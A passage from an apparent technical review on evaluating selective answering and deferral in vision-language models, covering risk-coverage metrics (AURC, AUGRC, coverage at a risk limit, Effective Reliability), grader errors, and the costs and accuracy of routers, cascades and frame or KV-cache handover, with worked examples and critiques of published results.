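$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.$$

This gives 0.189 for the original order and 0.208 for the new one. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected risk when the target coverage is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100%. AURC remains a common summary, for example in *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026).

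An error near the top raises the risk at every later step, so AURC counts it many times. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite AURC as an error rate in which each answer has a weight that depends on its rank. An error at rank $i$ from the top adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=i}^{n}\frac{1}{k}.$$

With ten answers, one error at the top rank adds 0.293 and one at the bottom adds 0.01.

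Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this weighting is wrong for comparing methods. Selective risk is useful to someone who has just received an answer, but an average over all thresholds should reflect the chance that the system accepts a wrong answer to an incoming question. They therefore divide the number of accepted errors by the total number of questions, including those whose answers the system withheld. AUGRC is the area under the resulting curve.

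| Rank of the error, out of ten | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Moving an error down one rank always lowers AUGRC by the same amount, here 0.01, but lowers AURC by 0.1 at the top of the list and by about 0.01 at the bottom.

Because of this, AURC can give a better score to a system that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. Traub and colleagues found this with two methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. The better method made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones were enough to give it the worse AURC. The photos behind these confident errors were highly ambiguous or mislabeled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. All of these tests used image classifiers, so rankings of VLM methods might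 change more or less.

AURC's extra weight on confident errors is useful, though, because these errors stop a system from meeting a strict risk limit. The new order does worse than the original at 10% risk because it has an error at rank 3. AURC reflects this difference, while AUGRC is 0.12 for both orders. Traub and colleagues suggest calculating AUGRC over part of the curve when some levels of risk or coverage are irrelevant to the application. An area calculated over the whole curve can hide a weakness at the coverage that matters. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of classifiers, describes a method that did better at 50% to 70% coverage but worse at 80%, and still had a favourable area.

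### Accuracy and ranking in one formula

AUGRC depends on two quantities, the accuracy $A$ with no abstention and the AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,A\,(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-A)^2.$$

Of the original ten answers, six are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer ranks higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. The formula gives $0.167 \times 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.12$. The second term, 0.08, would remain even with a perfect ranking, because at high coverage the system has to accept some wrong answers.

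A system that ranks its answers better can still have a worse AUGRC, where lower is better, if it makes more errors. A system with an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.036, while one with an accuracy of 0.7 and an AUROC of 0.95 has an AUGRC of 0.0555.

If the answering model is fixed and the developer is only choosing a confidence score, AUROC and AUGRC always rank the candidate scores in the same order, and either is suitable for a general comparison. AURC may rank them differently, and Rabanser and Papernot warn that AUROC can be higher for methods that don't give the best accuracy across coverage levels. AUROC is the wrong basis for choosing between systems whose answers differ, as happens when the developer changes the model or uses a selector that requires the model to zoom in before it answers.

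AURC mixes accuracy and ranking too, as *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out. That study of image classifiers also reports the coverage each system reaches at a fixed accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of molecule identification, instead rescales AURC so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The original ten answers would score 0.26 on this scale. Traub and colleagues cite evidence that a similar correction, subtracting the best possible AURC, doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy.

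### Putting a price on errors

Whitehead and colleagues proposed a measure for VQA called Effective Reliability. An accepted answer earns its VQA accuracy if at least one annotator agrees with it, and loses $c$ points if none does. An abstention scores 0. The system's score is the average over all questions.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the penalty implies a threshold. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is at least as good as abstaining when

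$$p \ge \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

This is Chow's rule with a deferral cost of $1/(1+c)$. The table gives the threshold for each of three penalties and CLIP-ViL's results as percentages of full credit. Whitehead and colleagues set the thresholds for the two confidence scores on separate questions.

| | $c = 1$ | $c = 10$ | $c = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied threshold | 0.50 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| Answer everything | 47.68 | −153.27 | −2162.82 |
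| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top answer probability | 54.77 | 21.93 | 2.82 |
| Selector | 55.47 | 25.93 | 8.00 |
| Perfect abstention | 70.01 | 70.01 | 70.01 |

Using a better selector barely changes the score when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but nearly triples it when the penalty is 100. Even then, the better selector earns less than half of the possible 70 points, and selecting by answer probability scores barely higher than answering nothing.

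Effective Reliability also distinguishes between the two orders of the ten answers. The table uses the best threshold for each.

| Measure | Errors at ranks 4, 7, 9, 10 | Errors at ranks 3, 8, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.189 | 0.208 |
| C@10% | 30% | 20% |
| C@20% | 60% | 70% |
| Effective Reliability, $c = 1$ | 0.4 | 0.5 |
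| Effective Reliability, $c = 10$ | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The original order is better when errors are serious, and the new one is better when they are minor. A developer who knows roughly how serious an error would be can choose between them, but AUROC and AUGRC would not help with that choice.

A single penalty still treats a wrong dose and a wrong shirt colour alike. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, a benchmark for text-only models, give each question its own cost of error, $L$. Language models estimated these costs by comparing questions four at a time and picking the failures with the greatest and least consequences. A right answer earns 1, as does declining a question that has no answer. Declining an answerable question costs $C_R$, since the user may have to turn to customer support or another system. For an answerable question, the threshold becomes

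$$p \ge \frac{L - C_R}{1 + L}.$$

With $C_R = 2$, the benchmark's main setting, a question with $L = 10$ is worth answering if the answer has at least a 73% probability of being correct. If declining were free, the threshold would be 91%. AURC, as researchers normally calculate it, doesn't account for how serious errors are, so it gives two systems the same value if their errors have the same confidence ranks.

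In that benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for the older GPT-5. But GPT-5 had a slightly higher overall score (0.735 against 0.730), mainly because it declined 79.6% of the questions that should be refused, compared with 62.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the benchmark's 15,000 questions should be refused, so it rewards caution more than many real applications would. By comparison, about 28% of the blind users' photo questions described earlier were unanswerable.

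### What coverage at a risk limit hides

C@R is easy to explain to someone who has to approve a system, but the usual way of calculating it is optimistic. Whitehead and colleagues report the largest coverage that any threshold could have achieved on the test questions, which can only be found using the correct answers. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about video with sound, does the same so that the comparison doesn't depend on how well each threshold was chosen. This is fair for comparing confidence scores, but a deployed system needs a threshold chosen before the correct answers are known.

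Whitehead and colleagues checked how much difference this makes by setting thresholds for VisualBERT on about 22,000 separate questions. The actual risk differed from its target by at most 0.26 percentage points, which is negligible for a 20% limit. But for a 1% limit, the selector's actual risk was 1.22%, more than a fifth above the limit.

Ties can make C@R misleading as well. Suppose the original answers at ranks 4 to 7, two right and two wrong, all have the same confidence score. A threshold must accept all four or none, so coverage at 20% risk is 30%. A program that cuts the sorted list anywhere could report 60% if the two right answers came before the two wrong ones in the file. VLMs that output round percentages, like Pixtral in the geometry study, produce many ties.

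*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, computes AURC by averaging over every possible order of the tied answers, so the result doesn't depend on file order. For C@R, it is safest to count only the coverages that a threshold can produce. Franc and colleagues' optimal rule can also accept a random share of the tied answers, but then the deployed system has to do the same.

C@R can also exaggerate small differences. If the risk-coverage curve is nearly flat around the risk limit, a slight change in risk changes C@R a lot. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach required Gemini-3-Pro to zoom in on the AdVQA images, its accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.4%, and C@10% for the correctness-only selector rose from 15.0% to 32.5%. They take this as evidence that zooming in makes answers easier to judge, which may be true, but AURC fell only from 12.8 to 11.9, and average coverage over seven risk limits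 rose only from 55.0% to 58.9%.

At very low risk, the result may depend on a few errors. If 10 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, the observed risk is 1%, but a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, even if the answers are independent. Training adds more variation. Over ten training runs, the CLIP-ViL selector's coverage at 1% risk averaged 15.66%, with a standard deviation of 0.71 percentage points, on a test set of more than 106,000 questions.

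### Estimation error in AURC

AURC uses every answer, but on a small test set it is also sensitive to a few of them, because it gives the top-ranked answers the most weight. For Gemini-3-Pro on V* Bench, the untrained judge's AURC was only 0.2 better than SIEVES's. With 955 answers, a single error at the top rank would add almost 0.8 to either figure, about four times the difference between them. The test also pooled five answers to each question, so one hard question can contribute five errors.

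Zhou and colleagues show that AURC calculated from a sample is generally a biased estimate of the population value, though it converges as the sample grows. If $G$ is the share of the population with a confidence score at or below that of a given answer, the answer's population weight is $-\ln(1-G)$, relative to an average of 1. This weight grows without limit towards the top of the ranking. In a sample of $n$ answers, the largest possible weight is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, which is 2.9 for ten answers and 7.5 for 1,000. A small test therefore can't give the most confident errors their full weight.

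Resampling the test set gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in a score. Traub and colleagues ranked their methods on 500 resampled test sets, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* used 200 to calculate 95% intervals. When questions share an image or a patient, the resampling has to keep each group of questions together.

### Counting the recipient's errors

These measures are not enough for a system that defers, because they don't cover what happens to a question after the handover. The whole-system loss from learning to defer can also serve as a test score. It adds the number of wrong final answers, whether from the model or the recipient, to the total handover penalties, then divides the sum by the number of questions.

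Suppose the system accepts the first six of the original ten answers, including one wrong answer, and defers the other four. Its selective risk is 16.7%. If the recipient gets one of the four wrong, the whole system's error rate is 20%. If the photos are blurred and the recipient gets three wrong, the error rate is 40%, the same as if the system had never deferred, but the selective risk is still 16.7%. In both cases, a penalty of 0.05 per deferral adds 0.02 to the average loss.

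AUGRC has the same limitation because it counts a withheld error as no error. For a system that defers, this amounts to assuming that the recipient needs no resources and makes no mistakes. Traub and colleagues describe an older measure, OC-AUC, that sets the errors in a reviewed portion of the cases to zero before calculating the result. A fixed penalty for each refusal, like the one Lei and colleagues use, accounts for the burden of asking someone else but not for their mistakes.

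For deferral, a more useful curve plots the error rate of the whole system against the share of questions deferred. It starts at the model's own error rate and ends at the recipient's. If the two make mistakes on different questions, the error rate may be lowest somewhere in between, and a developer can compare the improvement at that point with the cost of the handovers. Drawing the whole curve requires the recipient's answers to all the test questions, including those the system would not normally defer.

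### Wrong labels and unreliable graders

A 1% limit leaves little room for mistakes in the reference answers. If 1% of right answers are marked wrong because of bad labels, a system that never errs will appear to have an error rate of 1%. A lenient grader has the opposite effect. If it passes a quarter of the wrong answers, a system with a true error rate of 1.2% will appear to have a rate of 0.9%.

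For the thresholds chosen with a penalty of 100, Whitehead and colleagues checked by hand every accepted answer that had received no credit, for each model and confidence score. Across all models, about 93% of these answers were really wrong. The rest had received no credit for reasons such as incomplete reference answers, or because the model had given a synonym or a singular for a plural.

For CLIP-ViL, 5% of the penalised answers were unfairly marked when the threshold used answer probability, and 13% when it used the selector. This makes sense because a better selector removes real errors, so unfairly marked answers make up a larger share of the rest. Treating the unfairly marked answers as abstentions raised the selector's score from 8.74 to 9.31 in the run that was checked. Judging from the reported percentages, about six answers out of roughly 106,000 questions caused that change.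 The order of the methods stayed the same.

Automatic graders are harder to trust when the error limit is as low as 1%. SIEVES uses a text model to grade some answers, and its automatic coherence labels differed from human annotators' labels 8% of the time. A correctness grader with an 8% error rate could be too inaccurate to show whether a system meets a 1% limit, particularly if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is grading.

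A strict threshold leaves few apparent errors, fewer than 50 in the CLIP-ViL run, so checking them by hand is practical. The developer also needs to check a random sample of the answers marked correct, because correcting the apparent errors alone can only make the system look better. At a 1% limit, that sample has to be large, since a few hundred answers may contain only one or two missed errors.

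### What to report

A report on a selective system should show the risk-coverage curve and the number of answers used to compute it. It should also give C@R at the limits that matter for the application, with intervals, and the risk and coverage that a threshold set on separate data actually produced. If the system defers, the report should include the error rate of the whole system, the share of questions handed over, the financial cost and the waiting time. If the financial cost or waiting time is uncertain, results for several values are more useful than one total.

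An evaluation should also include trivial rules, such as answering everything, answering nothing, deferring everything, or accepting only one kind of answer. Rodriguez and Rohrbach's test of preset thresholds shows why. They chose the thresholds on one dataset and applied them to o3's answers on the five benchmarks, using Effective Reliability with a penalty of 2. SIEVES transferred better, averaging 12.2 against 6.6 for the correctness-only selector.

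o3 was right on 82.0% of the HR-Bench-8k questions, so answering all of them would have scored about 46, compared with 17.9 for SIEVES. On VizWiz, answering everything would have scored about −59, while SIEVES scored 6.3. Based on o3's accuracy in the main experiments, answering everything would have averaged about 7.5 over the five benchmarks, slightly more than the correctness-only selector. A developer with enough labelled examples to tell an easy application from a hard one could have had o3 answer everything on three of the benchmarks and nothing on the other two, for an average of about 24.

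## When a stronger model is worth calling

A system can use a stronger model in two ways. In a cascade, a cheaper model answers every question, and the system calls the stronger one only if it doesn't accept that answer. A router uses only the image and question to choose which model will answer. Either way, the stronger model has to correct enough errors to justify its price, and published comparisons sometimes leave out part of that price.

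### Paying for the small model first

Let $c_s$ be the cost of a call to the small model, $c_l$ the cost of a call to the large one, $c_r$ the cost of running the router, and $d$ the share of questions that go to the large model. The average cost per question is

$$\text{cascade} = c_s + d\,c_l, \qquad \text{router} = c_r + (1-d)\,c_s + d\,c_l.$$

If the small model costs 1 per question and the large model costs 10, a cascade that defers 30% of questions costs an average of 4.0 per question. A router that costs 0.1 per question lowers this to 3.8 because it skips the small model on the questions it sends to the large one. The cascade stops saving money over using the large model for everything when the deferred fraction $d$ reaches $1 - c_s/c_l$, where $c_s$ and $c_l$ are the costs of the small and large models. This limit is 90% here, and it would be 60% if the small model cost 4.

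The router's advantage of 0.2 assumes that both systems defer the same share of questions, but the cascade can also use the small model's answer and confidence score to decide which questions to defer. If the router has to send 33% of questions to the large model to match the cascade's accuracy, it costs 4.07 and loses its advantage. The router may still be faster, because a cascade runs both models in turn on each deferred question. Altered inputs can also cause needless deferrals, so a deferral rate measured on ordinary questions may not hold in use.

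### Accuracy on the questions that are left

Suppose the small model is right on 80% of all questions. It keeps 70% of them, defers the rest, and is right on 92% of those it keeps. It would then have been right on 52% of the deferred questions, since $(0.80 - 0.70 \times 0.92)/0.30 = 0.52$. The benefit of deferring depends on the large model's accuracy on those same questions.

| Large model's accuracy on deferred questions | System accuracy | Cost of each additional right answer |
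|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86.9% | 43 |
| 60% | 82.4% | 125 |
| 52% | 80.0% | no gain |

The last column divides the price of a large-model call by the improvement in accuracy on the deferred questions. At 75%, it is $10/(0.75-0.52)$. If avoiding an error is worth 100 times the price of a small-model call, deferring pays in the first row but not in the second. This is the earlier recipient-aware rule with the handover cost expressed as money.

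Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If the large model is right on 95% of the questions that the small model keeps, its overall accuracy is 89.0% in the first row and 84.5% in the second. Both figures are above 80%, but in the second row nearly half of the improvement is on questions the system never defers. A developer therefore has to test the large model on a sample of the deferred questions. On questions like the blurred tablet label, its accuracy may be close to the small model's.

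### What routers save on a benchmark

*VL-RouterBench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of routing between VLMs. It contains answers from 17 models to 30,540 questions from 14 datasets, covering general questions, mathematics and science, and charts and documents. The models include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

The routers learn from a record of which models were right and what each answer cost. For question $i$, the training target gives model $j$ no weight if it was wrong, and a weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}$ if it was right, where $C_{ij}$ is the cost of its answer. With $\lambda = 0$, the models that were right share the weight equally. As $\lambda$ grows, the weight shifts toward the cheapest model that was right.

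| System | Accuracy | Cost per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest single model | 62.43% | $0.14 |
| Strongest single model | 78.01% | $2.72 |
| RouterDC | 77.52% (± 1.04) | $1.04 |
| VLC | 78.09% (± 1.17) | $1.23 |
| MLP | 77.49% (± 0.56) | $1.13 |
| K-means | 70.01% | $2.21 |
| Oracle | 95.60% | $0.37 |

The oracle is a hypothetical router that always picks the cheapest model with a correct answer. RouterDC and VLC are networks trained on the image and question together, while MLP is a small classifier that uses ready-made numerical summaries of the image and the question. RouterDC had the best combined score for accuracy and cost.

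RouterDC nearly matched the strongest model at 38% of its cost. Huang and colleagues write that it cost one fifth as much, but their table doesn't support that figure. Of the ten routers in the table, only VLC beats the strongest model's mean accuracy, and its lead of 0.08 points is far smaller than the variation between training runs. In a separate test, an MLP router that combined the image and text differently reached 81.8% accuracy, but it cost $3.32, more than the strongest model. On this evidence, routing can either save money at about the same accuracy or raise accuracy at a higher cost.

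Some routers did worse than random routing at the same cost. Sending a random 80% of questions to the strongest model and the rest to the cheapest would cost about as much as K-means and score about 75%, five points more than K-means. RouterDC beats a random mix that costs the same by nearly ten points. Including a good mid-priced model in the random mix would make the baseline harder to beat.

Compared with the strongest model, RouterDC saves $1.68 on 10,000 questions and makes about 49 more errors, based on mean accuracies. The saving is 3.4 cents per additional error, so if an error costs the user or the organisation more than that, the strongest model is the better choice at these prices. The difference of 49 errors is within the noise, so the true figure could be much more favourable to the router. The dollar amounts also leave out the cost of running the router, which varies a lot between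 routers. MLP processed tokens about 23 times as fast as RouterDC.

### How much of the oracle's lead is luck

The gap of nearly 18 points between the strongest model and the oracle overstates the room for better routers, because the oracle benefits from every lucky guess. If 17 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99% of the time, since $1 - 0.75^{17} = 0.992$. The oracle would choose a correct model, and no real router could learn to do so.

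Lucky guesses can't explain the whole gap. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so their guesses aren't independent, and many of the document and chart questions have answers that are hard to guess. The published totals don't show how much of the gap comes from guessing. Repeating the runs or shuffling the answer options would help separate known answers from lucky guesses.

*Stable Curves, Unstable Items* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. It reports two runs of InternVL3-8B on the same 786 multiple-choice video questions with the same settings. Accuracy was 69.6% in the first run and 71.4% in the second, and 36 answers changed between right and wrong, which implies that 25 changed for the better and 11 for the worse. An oracle choosing the better answer for each question would beat the second run by 1.4 points, although both runs used the same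 model. The effect is probably larger with 17 different models.

However, models have different strengths. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Effective Router for Vision-Language Model Selection*, found that the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 43% of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong on a broad benchmark, while GPT-4o correctly answered 71% of the questions that Qwen got wrong. These percentages imply that GPT-4o alone was right about three times as often as Qwen alone was right. A router that could identify the questions only Qwen got right would improve on GPT-4o. Some of those correct answers are luck, though, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time on a four-option question that another model got wrong.

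The training target has the same weakness as the oracle, since it gives weight to a weak model that happens to guess right. Because weak models are usually cheap, a large $\lambda$ gives such a model most of the weight. A router trained on many examples can average out these lucky guesses, but it learns more slowly than the number of examples suggests.

### When the cheap route isn't cheap

Charts look like a good case for a cascade, because many questions about them seem to need only the printed text. In *SAFE-Cascade*, Dwivedi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts the text from a chart and passes it to GPT-5 mini, which answers without the image. A classifier then decides whether to accept that answer or call a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The classifier uses features such as the length of the extracted text and whether the answer appears in it.

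On 375 test questions, the paper reports 69.1% accuracy for the cascade, which sent 73.1% of questions to the VLM, and 67.7% for using the VLM every time. It treats the two accuracies as equal within the uncertainty and estimates that the cascade costs 9.3% less, at $1.81 per 1,000 questions instead of $2.00.

The published counts don't support the accuracy figure.

| What happened | Questions |
|---|---|
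| Accepted a right text answer | 60 |
| Called the VLM when only the VLM was right | 152 |
| Called the VLM although the text answer was right | 35 |
| Accepted a wrong text answer that the VLM would have corrected | 22 |
| Neither was right | 106 |

If the VLM was right on all 35 questions in the third row, the system had 247 right answers, or 65.9%. The VLM's accuracy implies that it got up to 15 of those 35 wrong, so the true figure is between about 62% and 66%, below the VLM alone. The results for other thresholds have a similar problem. At the highest threshold, the system is supposed to reach 52.0% while calling the VLM on 10.4% of questions. But the text route is right only 25.3% of the time, so those calls could raise accuracy to 35.7% at most.

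The reported costs are also inconsistent. The text route costs $1.23 per 1,000 questions, and every question takes it. If VLM calls cost $2.00 per 1,000, the cascade should cost $1.23 + 0.731 \times 2.00$, or about $2.69. The reported $1.81 would require a VLM price of about $0.79. At either price, sending every chart straight to the VLM appears cheaper than using the cascade.

With the text route at $1.23 and the VLM at $2.00, a cascade saves money only if it defers less than 39% of questions. A text route that is right on a quarter of questions can't come close to that without accepting many wrong answers. Better routing wouldn't help much, because Dwivedi and colleagues calculate that even a perfect router would call the VLM on 46% of questions.

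### Training the small model to know its limits

A developer who can retrain the small model can try to make it better at recognising its own errors. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, do this with a training loss called Gatekeeper. The small model first learns its task in the ordinary way. A further round of training then treats right and wrong answers differently:

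$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{right}} -\log p_i(y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \mathcal{U}).$$

$N$ is the number of examples in the batch, $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution over the possible answers to question $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct answer. $\mathcal{U}$ gives every answer the same probability, and KL measures how far $p_i$ is from it. If the model is right, the loss falls as its confidence in that answer rises. If it is wrong with 85% confidence on a four-option question, the loss pushes all four probabilities towards 25%, whereas ordinary training would push the model towards the correct answer. For longer answers, the same calculation applies to each token.

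The weight $\alpha$ controls a trade-off between the small model's overall accuracy and how well it defers. In image classification, low values separated right from wrong answers most clearly and gave the best deferral, but made the small model less accurate overall. High values left accuracy unchanged or slightly higher, but improved deferral less. Rabanser and colleagues describe the small model as unlearning the harder questions to concentrate on easier ones.

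This loss of accuracy can be harmless in a cascade. Suppose tuning lowers the small model's overall accuracy in the earlier example from 80% to 76%, but raises its accuracy on the 70% of questions it keeps from 92% to 95%. If the large model still gets 75% of the deferred questions right, the system's accuracy rises from 86.9% to 89.0%. The small model's extra mistakes are all on questions it defers, but they would matter if the phone lost its connection and the small model had to answer everything.

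The VLM tests used two sizes of PaliGemma, listed as 1B and 7B, on everyday visual questions, science diagrams, photo captions and descriptions of phone screens. The main results appear only in charts, which show better deferral with lower $\alpha$ for both question answering and captioning. For captions, the model's certainty also tracked factual accuracy more closely, with another language model judging the accuracy. The only baseline was untuned, so the tests don't show whether a separate selector trained on the same labels would have done better.

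For captions, the token-level loss counts any word that differs from the reference as wrong, so it may also lower the model's confidence in a good caption that uses different words. The setup also assumes that the small model makes every mistake the large one makes, so deferring can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. The comparison between Qwen and GPT-4o suggests that this assumption often fails between model families, though it may hold better within one family.

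### Adding frames instead of parameters

For video, the stage that uses more compute can be the same model with more frames. Sun and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 786 questions about short videos. The system gives the model 16 frames, then 32, then 128, and stops as soon as the model's confidence is high enough.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average frames |
|---|---|---|
| Always 128 frames | 76.5% | 128 |
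| Confidence cascade | 76.5% | 87.4 |
| 16 then 128 frames, with the correct answers as the gate | 78.8% | 58.0 |

The cascade matched the accuracy of 128 frames while using 68% as many. The paper doesn't describe choosing the threshold on separate questions, so this result may slightly overstate the cascade's performance. In the last row, the gate stops at 16 frames when the answer is right, which cuts the average to 45% of the full number. This isn't a usable system, because the gate has to know whether the answer is right, but it shows what better confidence estimates could achieve.

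That gate is also more accurate than using the full 128 frames, because adding frames sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Going from 128 to 256 frames changed 18 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Across four models and four sets of questions, the models answered between 12.5% and 25.5% of questions correctly with fewer frames or no video, but incorrectly with more. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, since the model gets many questions right from the text alone. In other cases, the added frames were misleading. In one example, they showed a clock at 5:59, but the question was about a later moment, when the clock showed 6:00.

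Sun and colleagues also tried a rule with no threshold on three other models. If the answers with 16 and 32 frames agree, the system stops, and otherwise it uses 64. This cascade averaged 36 to 38 frames, and its accuracy was within a point of each model's best with a fixed setting of up to 64 frames. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it improved accuracy to 77.1%, compared with 74.8% for always using 32 frames. For InternVL3.5-8B, always using 32 frames was slightly more accurate than the cascade (73.9% compared with 73.8%) and used fewer frames. Comparing a cascade only with its most compute-intensive stage can hide that a fixed setting using less compute is just as good.

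### Encoding the images again

The frame counts above apply when the system encodes each frame once and reuses the result. Before a VLM can answer, it has to turn every image into tokens and process them, which often takes far more computation than producing a short answer. In a cascade, the second model normally repeats this work from the raw images.

Sun and colleagues found that the cascade was 28.2% faster than always using 128 frames if the stages shared their work, but 13.7% slower if every stage started from scratch. Without sharing, the roughly 63% of questions that went through all three stages each required processing 176 frames. The cascade still processed about 8% fewer frames overall, but time doesn't rise in proportion to frames. The model needed 0.54 seconds for 16 frames and 2.31 seconds for 128, so the first stage took nearly a quarter as long as the last with an eighth of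 the frames.

Token prices can also leave out this cost. Huang and colleagues' total of 34.5 million tokens is about 66 per answer, while InternVL3.5 uses 256 for a single standard video frame. It is therefore unclear how fully the benchmark's prices include the images.

Sharing is harder when the second stage is a different model. In *Perceive Once, Escalate on Demand*, Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose BATON, a method that lets a large VLM use what a small one has already processed. As a transformer reads its input, each layer stores two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values. Later tokens draw on the earlier input only through this store, the KV cache, so it works as the model's memory of the video. BATON converts the small model's cache into one the large model can use, with a separate linear conversion for each layer. The large model then encodes only the current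 frame itself.

BATON trains the conversion so that the large model gives the same answers as it would after processing the whole video, which requires no ground-truth labels. This gives 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for the small model and 88.8% when the large model encodes everything again. Training the conversion to reproduce the large model's own cache produced a much closer match to that cache, but the large model's accuracy was then 83.4%, no better than the small model's.

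In these tests, models chose a robot's next action from a history of video frames. In the cascades below, 25% of decisions go from a two-billion-parameter model to a larger one. The figures in brackets are average computation per decision, in trillions of operations. The small model alone is right 84.0% of the time.

| Larger model and history | Encode again | Hand over memory | Always use larger model |
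|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16 frames | 88.5% (7.6) | 87.8% (5.5) | 88.8% (13.4) |
| 8 billion parameters, up to 64 frames | 89.6% (17.9) | 89.1% (11.3) | 90.2% (31.5) |
| 32 billion parameters, 16 frames | 90.4% (17.1) | 89.7% (9.0) | 91.4% (50.6) |

The handover lowers accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points and saves 28% to 47% of the computation. It also changes the break-even point. In the first row, the small model uses about 4.2 units per decision and the larger model alone uses 13.4, so a cascade that encodes everything again stops saving computation once it escalates about 69% of decisions. A handover adds only 5.2 units, so a system that escalated every decision would use about 9.4 units, still less than running the larger model alone, although accuracy would be lower.

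Giving the larger model a written description worked much worse. When it read the small model's caption of the history, it was right 75.8% of the time, or 83.2% after training on such captions, both below the small model's accuracy on its own. Similarly, in the prescription reader described at the start, a larger language model couldn't recover what the text-recognition stage had lost.

The method has limits for ordinary VQA. It needs access to the internals of both models, which must come from the same family, and each pair needs its own conversion. It saves work only on the history, because the large model still encodes the current view, so it would save nothing on a single photo of a tablet box. It also doesn't help the system decide when to escalate. On open-ended questions about indoor scenes, Zhou and colleagues found that the small model's confidence barely separated its right answers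 from its wrong ones, and they had to train a router to get a clear benefit.

### When another stage stops paying

The most thorough test of whether adding a third model improves on a two-model cascade used text-only models. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight language models and tested them on five benchmarks with nine confidence scores, choosing the best models and thresholds for each budget.

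Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Overfitting caused some of these failures, since a longer cascade has more thresholds to fit. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

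The explanation lies in what the confidence score measures. Let $A_1$ be the small model's accuracy and $A_2$ the large model's. Let $\text{AUROC}_1$ be the AUROC of the small model's score for its own answers, and $\text{AUROC}_2$ the AUROC of the same score for the large model's answers. Bouchard proves that, averaged over all deferral rates, the gain in accuracy over deferring the same share of questions at random is

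$$A_1(1-A_1)\left(\text{AUROC}_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - A_2(1-A_2)\left(\text{AUROC}_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If the small model is 80% accurate, the large model is 90% accurate and $\text{AUROC}_1$ is 0.85, the gain is 5.6 points when the score is unrelated to the large model's errors ($\text{AUROC}_2 = 0.5$). The gain falls to 2.9 points when $\text{AUROC}_2$ is 0.8, because the score then mostly flags questions that are hard for both models, so deferring them achieves little.

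Tests with simulated scores confirmed this. A third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks when the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and their signal was specific to the current model's errors. When the signal came mostly from difficulty shared by all the models, the gain disappeared, even though the AUROC was still 0.9. The real scores, except those trained to predict the benefit of escalating, had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80.

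Blur, glare and poor framing make a photo harder for every model, so VLM confidence scores may well reflect shared difficulty too. That would make extra stages even less useful, but nobody has run the same experiment on VLMs. One small check comes from the video cascade, where removing the 32-frame middle stage left accuracy at 76.5% and raised the average number of frames from 87.4 to 92.1. The middle stage therefore saved about 5% of frames, provided the stages shared them.

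Without sharing, the middle stage makes the cascade slower. Based on Sun and colleagues' timings and deferral rates, going straight from 16 to 128 frames would take about 2.1 seconds per question, roughly 9% less than always using 128. With the middle stage, the cascade takes 2.6 seconds, which is longer than always using 128.

A developer who does want several stages can use another of Bouchard's results to set the thresholds. At the best setting, the questions just below each threshold offer the same expected gain in accuracy per unit of additional cost. If escalating borderline questions gains 2 right answers per dollar at stage A and 5 at stage B, the system should escalate fewer at A and more at B. But each additional threshold needs enough labelled examples to set it, and makes it harder to keep a promised error limit for the whole system.

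## What human review costs and corrects

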